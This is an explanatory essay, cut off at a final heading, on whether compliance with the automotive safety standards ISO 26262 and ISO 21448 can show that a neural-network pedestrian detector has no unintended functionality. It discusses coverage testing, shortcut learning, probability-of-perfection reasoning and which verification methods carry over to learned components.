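# Can compliance with safety standards show that a learned system has no unintended functionality?

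## What counts as unintended functionality, and what does it mean to follow a standard?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to organise the development of electrical and electronic systems whose failure could hurt somebody. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in such systems. The part on software says that testing should give "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Unintended functionality is behaviour that a component can produce but that no requirement calls for. The phrase is fairly clear for a program that people wrote line by line, but much less clear for a component whose behaviour came from training on data. A companion standard, ISO 21448, now addresses part of this second case.

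### A detector that triggers the brakes

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking stops a car when it is about to hit a person and the driver has not reacted. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source system of this kind that runs in a driving simulator. Its detector is a neural network from the YOLO family, which divides each camera image into a grid of cells. For each cell, the network predicts boxes that might contain an object, a confidence score for each box, and what the object is. A final step removes duplicate boxes.

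In a production car with such a detector, hand-written code around the network receives the boxes, drops the ones with low scores, works out whether a collision is coming and commands the brakes. The network is the learned component, and everything else is ordinary software.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the units in the next layer. A detector can have millions of weights, and no engineer chooses them one by one. Developers collect images in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. A training program then runs the network on those images, measures how far its boxes are from the human ones, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the mismatch, over and over. Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with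 weights w on image x, and y for the human label. Training looks for weights that make this average small:

(1/N) × [ loss(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N; w), y_N) ]

That expression contains N examples but no description of a pedestrian. Any two settings of the weights that do equally well on those examples get the same score, however differently they behave on other images.

### What the two standards cover

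ISO 26262 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) covers only hazards that malfunctioning behaviour of those systems could cause, and explicitly excludes their "nominal performance". Nominal performance includes how well a detector finds pedestrians when every part works as designed. The software volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), has the same exclusion. The 2018 edition is still current, though ISO marked Part 6 for revision in July 2025.

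ISO 21448 covers what that exclusion leaves out. According to ISO (2022), it addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing has broken. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives misclassification by an object detector as an example. ISO says a separate standard is needed because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with departures from it. ISO 21448 covers emergency braking, and ISO names machine learning as a technology to which the standard is relevant. The standard excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse of a feature, and older functions such as airbags for which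 trusted test methods exist.

ISO also sorts the causes of hazardous events by standard. Applied to the pedestrian detector, the sorting looks like this:

| What happens | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the weights and boxes vanish | System fault | ISO 26262 |
| Hardware and code are sound, but the network misses a person in low sun | Functional insufficiency of an AI-based algorithm | ISO 21448 |
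| The driver trusts the feature too much and stops watching the road | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| An intruder exploits a security hole to suppress braking | Attack on the vehicle | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The line between the top two rows is partly a convention. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by *malfunctioning* behaviour, and ISO 21448 uses the same definition with "hazardous" in place of that word. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which would put them under ISO 26262, but it keeps them separate because the remedies differ. The distinction is even less clear in a glossary for European work on automated driving. CCAM Taxonomy's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2024) defines the term as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent", so a missed pedestrian would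 seem to qualify if the designers meant the network to find pedestrians. A developer who claims compliance with only one of the two standards therefore needs to state which of the network's failures the claim covers.

### From hazard to safety case

Under ISO 26262, analysts first identify hazards. For the braking system, these include braking hard for no reason on a fast road with traffic close behind, and failing to brake at all because of a fault. For each hazard, analysts estimate how often the car will be in a situation where the hazard matters, how well the people involved could still avoid harm, and how bad the harm would be. These estimates determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest) and sets how rigorous development must be. Analysts also give each hazard a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the car shall not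 brake hard unless a collision is imminent". The goal has the same ASIL as its hazard, and so, normally, does every requirement that engineers derive from the goal.

Development then follows a V shape. Engineers work down the left side, refining the safety goals into system requirements, software requirements, an architecture and finally the design and code of individual units. They then work up the right side, testing the units, joining them together and testing the larger pieces. They check each stage against the specification at the same level on the left, so the scheme works only if that specification exists.

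The results go into a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) lists what a safety case contains under ISO 26262: the hazards, the safety goals, the path from goals to software requirements, the results of verification and testing, and an argument that the hazards and requirements are complete enough. It also states the underlying principle that if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. This principle does not require a measured error rate.

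### What a claim of compliance amounts to

To claim compliance with ISO 26262, a developer must meet each requirement, tailor the safety activities and show that the requirement does not apply, or give a reason why not meeting it is acceptable and have that reason evaluated. Many requirements come with a table that grades methods for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. The developer may use an unlisted method instead of a listed one if they justify the choice. Two projects can therefore comply with the same clause after doing rather different work.

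ISO describes the listed methods as contributing to confidence "in achieving compliance with the corresponding requirement", that is, confidence that the developer has met the requirement. Inferring from this how the software behaves is a further step, and what can be inferred depends on the requirement.

Reviewers with a set degree of independence check the work. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines three kinds of check. An audit examines whether the process as carried out meets its objectives. A confirmation review examines whether a document provides convincing evidence. An assessment examines whether the system or one of its elements achieves the objectives of the standard. The British edition of another part, BSI's *ISO 26262-9:2018* (2018), carries a notice that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

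ISO 21448 leaves more to judgement. ISO presents it as a "general argument framework and guidance", and Borg and colleagues point out that each organisation decides how to gather the evidence and how to argue that it is enough. They used a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. SMIRK has a deliberately tiny operational design domain (the conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work). The safety case for its detector is still large, with 34 separate items of evidence.

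### Three things that engineers might call unintended

Unintended functionality, in its oldest sense, is surplus code. Suppose the hand-written software around the detector still contains a test-track routine that switches off braking when a certain diagnostic message arrives. Nobody wanted the routine in the production car, but it is in particular lines of code, and a reviewer who tries to trace those lines back to a requirement will find none.

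Behaviour can also meet its specification and still create a danger that nobody intended. In one ISO example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. ISO calls the circumstance that led to the mistake a triggering condition, meaning a condition in a driving scenario that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. If the pedestrian detector's requirements mention only people who stand, walk or run, a network that never marks a person in a wheelchair violates none of them, because the specification is incomplete. The network may also achieve its required detection rate even though most of the people it misses are children at dusk.

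Learned behaviour that nobody specified is a separate matter, since it involves no surplus code and may never yet have caused any danger. Suppose most of the pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings. White stripes then predict "pedestrian" fairly well, and training may produce weights that respond partly to the stripes. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the one the designers meant the network to use, is called a shortcut. On test images from the same streets, the network still puts its boxes in the right places, but for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki make the general point that training can fit a model to incidental details of the training set that do not hold on the road.

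A code reviewer would not find the shortcut in this case, because the program that multiplies and adds is the same whichever weights it loads. The requirements would not normally forbid it either, since they cover people and boxes but don't specify which pixels may count as evidence. When somebody steps off the kerb where there are no stripes and the system draws no box, the shortcut is plainly a functional insufficiency, and the missing stripes are its triggering condition. Until someone establishes that the shortcut can contribute to a hazard, ISO's only term for it is "potential functional insufficiency", because an actual one, by definition, leads to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse.

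The phrase "no requirement calls for it" is somewhat hard to apply to a network, because it presupposes requirements that settle what the component should do. Salay and Czarnecki doubt that anyone can write complete requirements for a category like "pedestrian", which people grasp partly through examples. They also reject the idea that the training set can stand in for the missing specification. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a training set covers only the inputs it includes, and nothing guarantees that those are representative. ISO 21448 does not solve this problem, because it defines intended functionality as "specified functionality" at the level of the whole vehicle. A shortcut is invisible at that level as long as the car brakes when it should.

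Stated as a relation between input and output, the behaviour is "scores a box higher when there are stripes under it". No requirement calls for the network to do this, so on this reading the shortcut is unintended functionality from the day training ends, whether or not any box has yet been wrong.

### Three strengths of claim

People who say that a component has no unintended functionality may be making claims of different strength. Let U be the set of behaviours that the detector can produce but no requirement calls for. Let H be the members of U that could contribute to harm somewhere in the operational design domain.

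- No unintended functionality: U is empty.
- No hazardous unintended functionality: U may have members, but H is empty.
- No unreasonable risk from unintended functionality: H may have members, but the harm they could do is improbable or mild enough to accept.

If a detector draws boxes around mannequins in shop windows, too far from the road ever to affect the brakes, the claim that U is empty is false, but the other two claims can still be true. The zebra-crossing shortcut makes the claim that H is empty false if the lack of stripes causes the car to fail to detect a person anywhere in the operational design domain. Whether the shortcut also creates unreasonable risk depends on how often that happens and how severe the harm is. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and calls it unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal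 moral concepts". A developer might quantify this by deriving a tolerable rate of accidents per kilometre from traffic statistics.

Each claim implies the weaker ones, but not vice versa. Even an empty U would not make the car safe, because hardware can break and required behaviour can be dangerous. The testing clause in ISO 26262 is worded like the strongest claim, although the word "confidence" softens it. The stated goal of both standards is the absence of unreasonable risk.

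### The argument from compliance

For the pedestrian detector, the argument that compliance supports confidence runs as follows.

1. The developer has identified the hazards of the braking system and derived requirements from them that settle what the detector should and should not do.
2. The methods in ISO 26262, applied with the rigour that the ASIL demands, would very probably reveal any behaviour of the detector that those requirements do not call for.
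3. The analysis and testing in ISO 21448 would very probably reveal the conditions under which the detector behaves hazardously although nothing has broken.
4. The developer has followed both standards, and independent reviewers have confirmed it.
5. The developer has removed all the unintended functionality that this work revealed.
6. Therefore, there is good reason for confidence that the detector has no unintended functionality.

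The argument uses only these two standards and leaves aside ISO/PAS 8800, a later document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Project records can show whether the developer followed the standards and dealt with the findings. An audit of a single project cannot show whether the methods would catch unintended behaviour in a neural network, because that depends on the methods themselves. Whether the requirements settle what the detector should do depends on how precisely anyone can define a pedestrian.

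A weaker version of the argument keeps the premises but concludes only that the detector has no *hazardous* unintended functionality. The weakest version concludes only that any unintended functionality creates no unreasonable risk. Methods that miss some behaviours can still support this last conclusion, provided there is separate reason to think the missed behaviours are rare or harmless.

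## How does ISO 26262 give confidence about hand-written software, and is that confidence earned?

The argument from compliance depends on the claim that the methods ISO 26262 prescribes would very probably reveal any behaviour that no requirement calls for. Engineers devised those methods for hand-written code. If the methods work poorly on such code, there is little reason to expect them to work well on a neural network. Even if they work well, the reasons may not apply to a learned component, so its developer needs to know what those reasons are.

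### Two clauses and a change of wording

The 2011 edition of Part 6 states the goal in two clauses, both of which Salay and Czarnecki reproduce. Clause 9.4.3 lists what developers must demonstrate by testing a software unit, the smallest piece of code they test on its own. The list includes the specified functionality (item c) and "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality" (item d). Testing for specified functionality is straightforward in principle. A tester chooses an input and checks the output against a requirement. Testers can't do this for item (d), because there is no requirement for unintended functionality from which to derive a test.

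Clause 9.4.5 also requires developers to measure how much of the requirements and how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, "to demonstrate that there is no unintended functionality". If the structural coverage is too low, they must specify more test cases or give a rationale.

The 2018 edition dropped the wording about demonstrating that unintended functionality is absent, which is a much stronger standard than having confidence in its absence. In ISO (2018), the goal of confidence is in clause 9.4.2(d), which now refers to unintended "functionality and properties" and applies to reviews and analyses as well as tests. The coverage clause, renumbered 9.4.4, calls for evidence that the developer has adequately achieved the objectives of unit testing. It mentions unintended functionality only in an example, as one of several things that coverage analysis "can reveal", along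 with dead code and inadequate requirements.

The objectives at the start of the same chapter are narrower still, requiring sufficient evidence that the unit has no undesired functionality or properties "regarding functional safety". This is close to claiming that a component has no *hazardous* unintended functionality, but the current text doesn't support the stronger claim that it has none at all. A third edition may change the wording again. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024) reported that work on it was just starting and gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date.

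### How a gap in coverage exposes surplus code

ISO 26262 lists three metrics for the structural coverage of a software unit. The third is modified condition/decision coverage, which engineers shorten to MC/DC.

| Metric | What the tests must do for 100% | Highly recommended at | Recommended at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | ASIL A, B | ASIL C, D |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision come out each way at least once | ASIL B, C, D | ASIL A |
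| MC/DC | Show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself | ASIL D | ASIL A, B, C |

Suppose a routine contains the line "if the collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, brake", and does nothing otherwise. One test with a collision 1 second away runs every statement. Branch coverage also needs a test in which the collision is further off. MC/DC matters when a decision combines conditions, for example "if the collision is close *and* the detector's score is high". It then needs one test where both conditions hold, one where only the distance condition fails, and one where only the score condition fails. With n independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would need 2ⁿ.

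ISO sets no percentage that every project must reach, but it treats a missing or low target as insufficient unless the developer gives a rationale.

*Assisted Coverage Closure* (Nellis, Kesseli and colleagues, 2015) explains why measuring coverage can help find surplus behaviour. Suppose the tests cover every case in the requirements. If the programmers left out a feature or built it wrongly, some test should fail. If they built something extra, every test may pass, but part of the code will probably never have run, which is a clue that the extra behaviour exists.

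The test-track routine that somebody left in the production car shows how this works. Here is a simplified braking routine that contains it:

```
request = NONE
if time_to_collision < 1.5:
    request = FULL_BRAKING
if message == TRACK_TEST:
    request = NONE
return request
```

The requirements say the car must brake fully when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away and must not brake otherwise. They don't mention a track-test message. A tester working from them writes one test with a collision 1 second away and another with a collision 3 seconds away, both with an ordinary message on the line. Both tests pass. The code's two decisions have two possible outcomes each, and the tests cover three of the four (collision close, collision not close and message ordinary), so branch coverage is 75%. The coverage tool marks the line that cancels the braking request as never run, and someone has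 to explain it.

Explaining a gap takes judgement, because it can have several causes. Those that Nellis and colleagues list are requirements that the testers forgot to cover, features that nobody needs, requirements too vague to describe a feature fully, and code that no input can reach. Unreachable code may be a programming error, a leftover from an automatic code generator, or a deliberate defence against faults that should never occur. In this example, the engineer finds a feature that no requirement calls for. Nellis and colleagues hold that developers must remove such features from safety-critical software.

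A project can also reach 100% coverage without investigating each gap, in which case the figure is not evidence about unintended functionality. Nellis and colleagues built a tool that, for an uncovered piece of code, either computes an input that reaches it or tries to prove that no input can. For the braking routine, the tool would find that the track-test message reaches the uncovered branch. If the engineer adds that input to the test suite and records the routine's output as the expected result, coverage rises to 100% and the switch stays in the car. Nellis and colleagues therefore insist that the expected result come only from the requirements. They note that DO-178C, the corresponding standard for airborne software, forbids developers to reach full coverage by generating inputs blindly.

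The choice of metric matters too. A programmer could have written the same switch as a condition inside the first decision:

```
if time_to_collision < 1.5 and message != TRACK_TEST:
    request = FULL_BRAKING
```

The same two tests now run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision, so statement and branch coverage are both 100%. MC/DC is incomplete because no test has changed only the message. ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC only at ASIL D, so at ASIL C a team could meet its branch coverage target and still ship the switch, unless another method caught it.

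ISO 26262 also recommends other methods, and they are strong for hand-written code. It highly recommends static code analysis at every ASIL and inspection, in which people read the code, from ASIL B upwards. Its design rules make the code feasible to read by calling for small components, no hidden flow of data or control, and no unconditional jumps. It lists "comprehensibility only to a few experts" as an indicator of excessive complexity. An inspector who reads the line above will ask what the track-test message is for. But some suppliers rely almost entirely on coverage. *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook by the tool vendor Ansys, goes through the standard clause by clause and names only the company's coverage product for the clause on unintended functionality.

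### An error that full coverage misses

Suppose the fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds gives way to one that depends on speed. A short routine looks it up in a table with one entry for each band of 10 km/h, up to 120 km/h:

```
table = [1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 0.14, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 1.6]
return table[floor(speed / 10)]
```

The entry for 70 to 80 km/h should be 1.4, but somebody typed 0.14. At 75 km/h, the car should start to brake about 29 metres from the pedestrian, but with the wrong entry it starts at about 3 metres.

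Testers try the routine at 5, 45 and 115 km/h, and all three results are correct. The code contains no decisions, so the first test runs every statement and leaves no branch to take or condition to vary. Structural coverage is then complete on all three metrics, but the error remains because it is in the data, and coverage measures only which code has run. More generally, Nellis and colleagues write that full code coverage does not ensure that the code "meets its intent".

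For this routine the remedy is easy. The table has twelve entries, the specification gives the right value for each, and one person can compare them in a few minutes or write twelve tests. ISO 26262 already treats calibration data, the constants that engineers tune, as a separate input to unit verification. The pedestrian detector is also a fairly short program that reads a table, but its table holds the weights, and no document gives the correct value of any of them. (Coverage measures for a network's neurons are a separate proposal with its own evidence.)

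### Does a sound process predict a sound product?

Coverage is one of 83 software methods that Salay and Czarnecki count in the 2011 edition. A defender of the standard could fairly reply that inspection catches what coverage misses, that fault injection catches what inspection misses, and so on. The defender is then making an empirical claim about the methods as a whole, that software from projects that follow the standard should contain less unintended behaviour than it would have otherwise.

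Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, found "little compelling evidence" that standards for safety-critical software are effective overall. Their report, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, covers a 2014 workshop they organised to find ways of testing such standards. They argue that relying on compliance without this evidence is an experiment in which developers build the software first and find out later whether the system is safe. The experiment is unplanned because hardly anyone collects the data that would settle the question. Evidence is also scarce for individual techniques such as MC/DC testing, which uses the most demanding coverage metric in ISO 26262. Experts disagree about how well it works, and Graydon and Holloway found little public data on it.

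It is hard to judge whether ISO 26262 earns that confidence, partly because nobody has agreed what it would mean for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway observe that the standard's promise of guidance to "help avoid" risk is too vague to test. They collect several possible meanings from a workshop. A standard might reduce uncertainty about how the software behaves, or prevent particular mistakes that have caused accidents before. It could also teach developers good habits, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give certifiers leverage to demand safer designs.

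The argument from compliance needs a standard that reduces uncertainty about the software's behaviour. If ISO 26262 helps mainly by screening out bad firms, compliance is a sign of a capable team, and the individual clauses may contribute little. Several people at the workshop took roughly this view of the best teams, which they thought would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard. A team's skill with hand-written code is weaker evidence about a network the team has trained, because the work is so different.

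*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, is harsher. It says existing certification schemes have a "mixed record" and calls some of them largely ineffective and others counterproductive. The committee wanted developers to make an explicit case about the software itself, combining tests with analysis because testing alone would usually be insufficient. But it expected that the case would inevitably also rely on evidence about how developers had built the software. The committee also acknowledged that its own field had limited data.

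Practitioners also have doubts. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, written by assessors for the same 2014 workshop, argues that only use in the field, not judgment on the day of delivery, can establish a satisfying degree of fitness, though better standards could make that lesson much cheaper. The paper draws on confidential cases, only one of which involved a product that was declared compliant and then proved unfit, so it is better evidence of weak assessments than of unsafe products. Ward, who heads functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, says that "tick box" mentalities persist in the car industry after nearly 20 years of experience with ISO 26262.

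### The reply from service experience

Defenders of standards can point to aviation. Airliners have depended on software for decades, the developers of that software follow demanding standards, and commercial flight is very safe. The National Research Council itself said that investigators had generally not blamed software directly for air disasters. Graydon and Holloway quote a researcher who credits standards with dramatically lowering accident rates in some industries.

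They don't accept the inference. Safe operation and compliance may occur together because careful developers produce both. Nobody has measured the correlation properly either, which would be hard because serious failures are rare, standards have gone through several versions and some assessors are more lenient than others. They also caution that a standard that worked for past systems may work less well for systems with more complex software or more autonomy, which bears directly on the pedestrian detector.

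The record also includes faults that testing had missed. In February 2005, a data bus failed in a computer that managed fuel on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. A working backup was available, but faulty software logic kept the failing computer in control. One engine lost power and a second began to fluctuate before the pilot landed in Amsterdam. That August, a Boeing 777 out of Perth showed its pilot that it was both flying too fast and about to stall. A sensor had failed, and the unit that processed its data had recorded the failure, but a software flaw stopped the unit from rechecking the sensor after a restart. Both crews landed safely, according to the National Research Council.

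The software in both aircraft had presumably behaved well for a long time before a hardware failure exposed the flaw. Such incidents are compatible with a very low accident rate. Aviation's service record is therefore good evidence that dangerous software failures are rare in that industry, under its standards and habits of investigation. It is much weaker evidence that the software contains no unintended behaviour, and it doesn't show how much the standards contribute to that rarity.

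### The probability that software has no faults

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers a theory of how compliance could support confidence even though nobody can measure its effect directly. It starts from the question of what the extra work required for more critical software achieves. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels. Yet developers who do their work well expect these checks to find almost nothing, and finding many faults at that stage would cast serious doubt on the whole development.

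They answer that it raises the probability that the software has no faults that could lead to failures of the severity under consideration. Specialists often call this the probability of perfection. Software that is perfect in this sense may still have harmless surplus behaviour, so perfection corresponds to the claim that the software has no hazardous unintended functionality.

Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free. Let q be the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does have a fault, where a demand is an occasion on which the software has to do its job, such as a flight or an encounter with a pedestrian. Fault-free software never fails. The probability that the software gets through n independent demands without a failure is then

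p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays constant, so the chance that the software never fails cannot drop below p, however long it is in service.

Tests without failures then raise p. By Bayes' rule, after r independent tests that all succeed, the probability that the software is fault-free becomes

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

Suppose that the developer's compliance justifies a prior probability of 0.9 that the software is fault-free, and that faulty software would fail on average once in 1,000 demands. The developer runs 2,000 tests and sees no failure. Faulty software would pass all of them with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. The probability that the software is fault-free rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135), or about 0.985.

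The possibility of perfection greatly raises the chance that a component never fails. On these numbers, a component that is probably perfect has a 0.0148 × 0.001 chance of failing on the next demand, or about 1.5 in 100,000. Over a million demands, it has a 98.5% chance of never failing, while a component that certainly has a fault and fails at exactly that rate has less than one chance in a million.

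Both inputs to the calculation are open to challenge. If q, the probability that faulty software fails on a given demand, is 1 in 100,000, faulty software would pass 2,000 tests 98% of the time. Passing them therefore raises the probability of perfection only from 0.9 to 0.902. Nobody knows q, so Rushby and colleagues use a result that gives the worst case over all its possible values. With a prior of 0.9 and 2,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case probability of no failure in the next 2,000 demands is about 0.97. For the next million demands it is about 0.90, barely above the prior.

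This explains why Rushby and colleagues do not ask for a lifetime guarantee on the day of certification. Flight tests before certification may supply about 1,000 demands, whereas all the aircraft of a successful type may make between 100 million and a billion flights. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by the time they wrote. They propose that certifiers need confidence only for the first six months or so, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports confidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. On this account, the service record counts as evidence, provided that somebody monitors it.

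The prior is the weaker input. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it with experiments, such as asking certifiers how many of 100 compliant systems they would expect ever to fail because of a given kind of flaw, and counting systems that have been in long use without failing. The figure of 0.9 in the example above is only an illustration. A developer who says that compliance justifies 0.9 is relying on the evidence that Graydon and Holloway could not find. The theory reasonably describes what compliance would contribute if standards work, but it can't show that they work.

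*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) agrees that the possibility of perfection allows confidence to grow as successes accumulate, but warns that a run without failures may have other explanations, which an assessor needs other evidence to rule out. The test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an output is right, may fail to flag real failures. The tests may also be so similar that 2,000 of them amount to far fewer independent trials. For example, testing a braking system 2,000 times with the same simulated pedestrian on the same dry road provides an amount of evidence closer to that of one test.

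### What one failure does to the argument

Now suppose one of the 2,000 tests fails. Fault-free software cannot fail a test, so the numerator in Bayes' rule becomes 0.9 × 0, and the probability of perfection falls to zero. The same would happen with a prior of 0.999999. The long-run prediction loses the constant term that kept it from falling toward zero, leaving only (1 − q)ⁿ.

A project can recover from such a failure when the code is hand-written. An engineer traces the failure to particular lines or to a table entry, corrects it and produces a new version, and the argument starts again for that version. Salay and Czarnecki explain that ISO 26262 treats every failed test as serious because developers can eliminate any software error on an input they know about, whereas nobody can eliminate random hardware failures, for which a very low rate is acceptable. The old prior does not automatically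 apply to the new version, because the process let a fault through and repairs can introduce new ones. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 242 medical device recalls for faulty software, 192 of which came from defects that developers had introduced during maintenance.

If the developer cannot remove the error, they can only claim that it is rare enough. When one of 2,000 independent tests fails, the chance of failure could still be as high as 2.4 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing a much lower rate takes many more tests, so test mileage becomes very important under ISO 21448.

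A pedestrian detector is in this position from its first test run because, as Salay and Czarnecki note, a trained model typically makes some errors on its test set. The developer can retrain it with the missed pedestrians included, but this may change every weight, and the new network will usually miss other pedestrians. The developer could instead write the requirement as a rate, for example that the detector shall find 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so that a single miss no longer violates it. The claim that the detector meets this requirement is again a claim about a rate, and it would be true of a network that always misses the same few people.

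## Which ISO 26262 methods still work on a neural network?

The methods in ISO 26262 work on hand-written code largely because engineers can read the code and compare it with a specification. A learned pedestrian detector has an incomplete specification, and nobody can read its weights. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki checked each requirement in the standard's software volume to see which methods still apply to machine learning. They used the 2011 edition and described the safe use of machine learning as a field still in its infancy.

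### Two obstacles

To program a component that meets the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", engineers would need a list of conditions that an image meets exactly when it shows a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Salay and Czarnecki contrast this requirement with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which they think engineers can specify fully and implement with radar or lidar and ordinary signal processing. They propose that developers use machine learning for a safety requirement only when a programmed component would be inadequate. This rule is sensible, but it means that learned components appear mainly where the specification is incomplete. The argument from compliance assumes that the requirements settle what a component should and should not do, which is false for these components.

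The car industry reported the same difficulty. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports that specifying low-level requirements that a tester can verify emerged as one of the greatest challenges in six workshops with Swedish companies. The paper also reviews 64 papers on checking systems that use machine learning, and none of their solutions addressed how to specify requirements.

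The other obstacle is that people cannot interpret a neural network's implementation. Some learned models are readable. A Bayesian network that forecasts the weather, for example, may have a node labelled "precipitation type", but a neural network's weights have no such labels. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a person who could read a trained pedestrian classifier would notice bad logic in it even without a specification, because everybody knows what a pedestrian looks like. If neural networks were readable, human reviewers could therefore make up for part of the missing specification.

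### What the scores measure

To estimate the damage, Salay and Czarnecki scored the standard's verification methods (reviews and analyses of the design and code) and its testing methods. For each Automotive Safety Integrity Level a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method still applies despite the obstacle being considered and 0 if it doesn't. R(m, a) is 2 if ISO highly recommends the method at level a and 1 if the method is only recommended. With only three methods, if the highly recommended one applied and the two recommended ones did not, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged the scores over the four levels.

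| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Both obstacles at once (range implied by the rows above) | 0 to 0.26 | 0.49 to 0.52 |

The last row is not in the study. It follows from the other two if a method that fails under either obstacle also fails when both are present. A pedestrian detector has a partial specification, so it belongs between the second and third rows.

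The scores measure how much of the standard's recommended work a team could still carry out, not how many faults that work would find. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) also points out this omission. The 0.97 for testing must include at least some of the three structural coverage metrics, since leaving out all three would push it below 0.92, but it doesn't show whether coverage of a network's internals can reveal anything. The values of C(m) are also the judgement of two researchers, and a method that applies only after heavy adaptation counts as much as one that applies unchanged.

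In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) sorted the standard's 34 techniques for single software units into those that work on a learned component as they stand, those that need adapting and those that don't apply. About 40% did not apply. For instance, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. They suggested that ISO state the intent of such rules, in this case clarity, so that developers could achieve it by other means.

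### Five methods on the pedestrian detector

In **requirements tracing**, engineers link each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it, often just by putting the requirement's number in a comment. Code without a link may turn out to be unwanted functionality, like the test-track routine that cancels braking. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) explain that engineers cannot link a network's weights to requirements in this way, because tracing needs requirements detailed enough to write code from. If engineers could break "find pedestrians" down that far, they could program the detector without a network. A training program could record which images influenced a given weight most, but Aravantinos and Diehl consider such links useless in practice because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron.

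**Inspection** is the method most limited by unreadable weights. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, asked two functional safety experts how to adapt it, and they advised inspecting the training tools and the design of the network's architecture. People can read both, but neither contains the zebra-crossing shortcut. Even if inspectors could read the weights, they might have to start again with each version. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on a slightly different set of images can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily.

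**Static analysis.** According to the recommendation from the same interviews, current tools already cover static analysis. That is plausible for the program that runs the network, where a tool can show that no instruction reads past the end of an array. For the weights, Salay and Czarnecki suggest solvers that try to prove that a network has a stated property. A proof can cover infinitely many images, which no test set can. But somebody must first state the property mathematically, and proving that a network "does not rely on zebra stripes" would require defining zebra stripes in terms of pixels.

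**Fault injection** carries over well to neural networks. Testers can break connections in the network or change weights at random, then check whether the surrounding code detects the fault. This gives evidence about one of the hazards that ISO 26262 covers, a memory fault that makes bounding boxes disappear, but not about what the undamaged weights do. The experts whom Henriksson and colleagues interviewed also valued fault injection, but mainly for checking that a slight change in the input image doesn't cause a large jump in the output.

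**Requirements-based testing.** A tester can show the detector an image and compare its boxes with those drawn by people, but it is hard to generalise from the images tested. ISO recommends dividing inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and testing examples from each. In the hand-written braking routine, one collision 1 second away can stand for any collision less than 1.5 seconds away, because an engineer can see that the same lines of code handle them all. A neural network may treat inputs differently even when they look equivalent to a person. It may detect one adult walking in daylight 20 metres ahead and miss another because of a patterned coat.

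Engineers can still apply most testing procedures to a neural network, but a passed test implies much less than it does for hand-written code. Engineers can read hand-written code, which gives them a reason to trust how it behaves on inputs they haven't tested.

### Errors that nobody can remove

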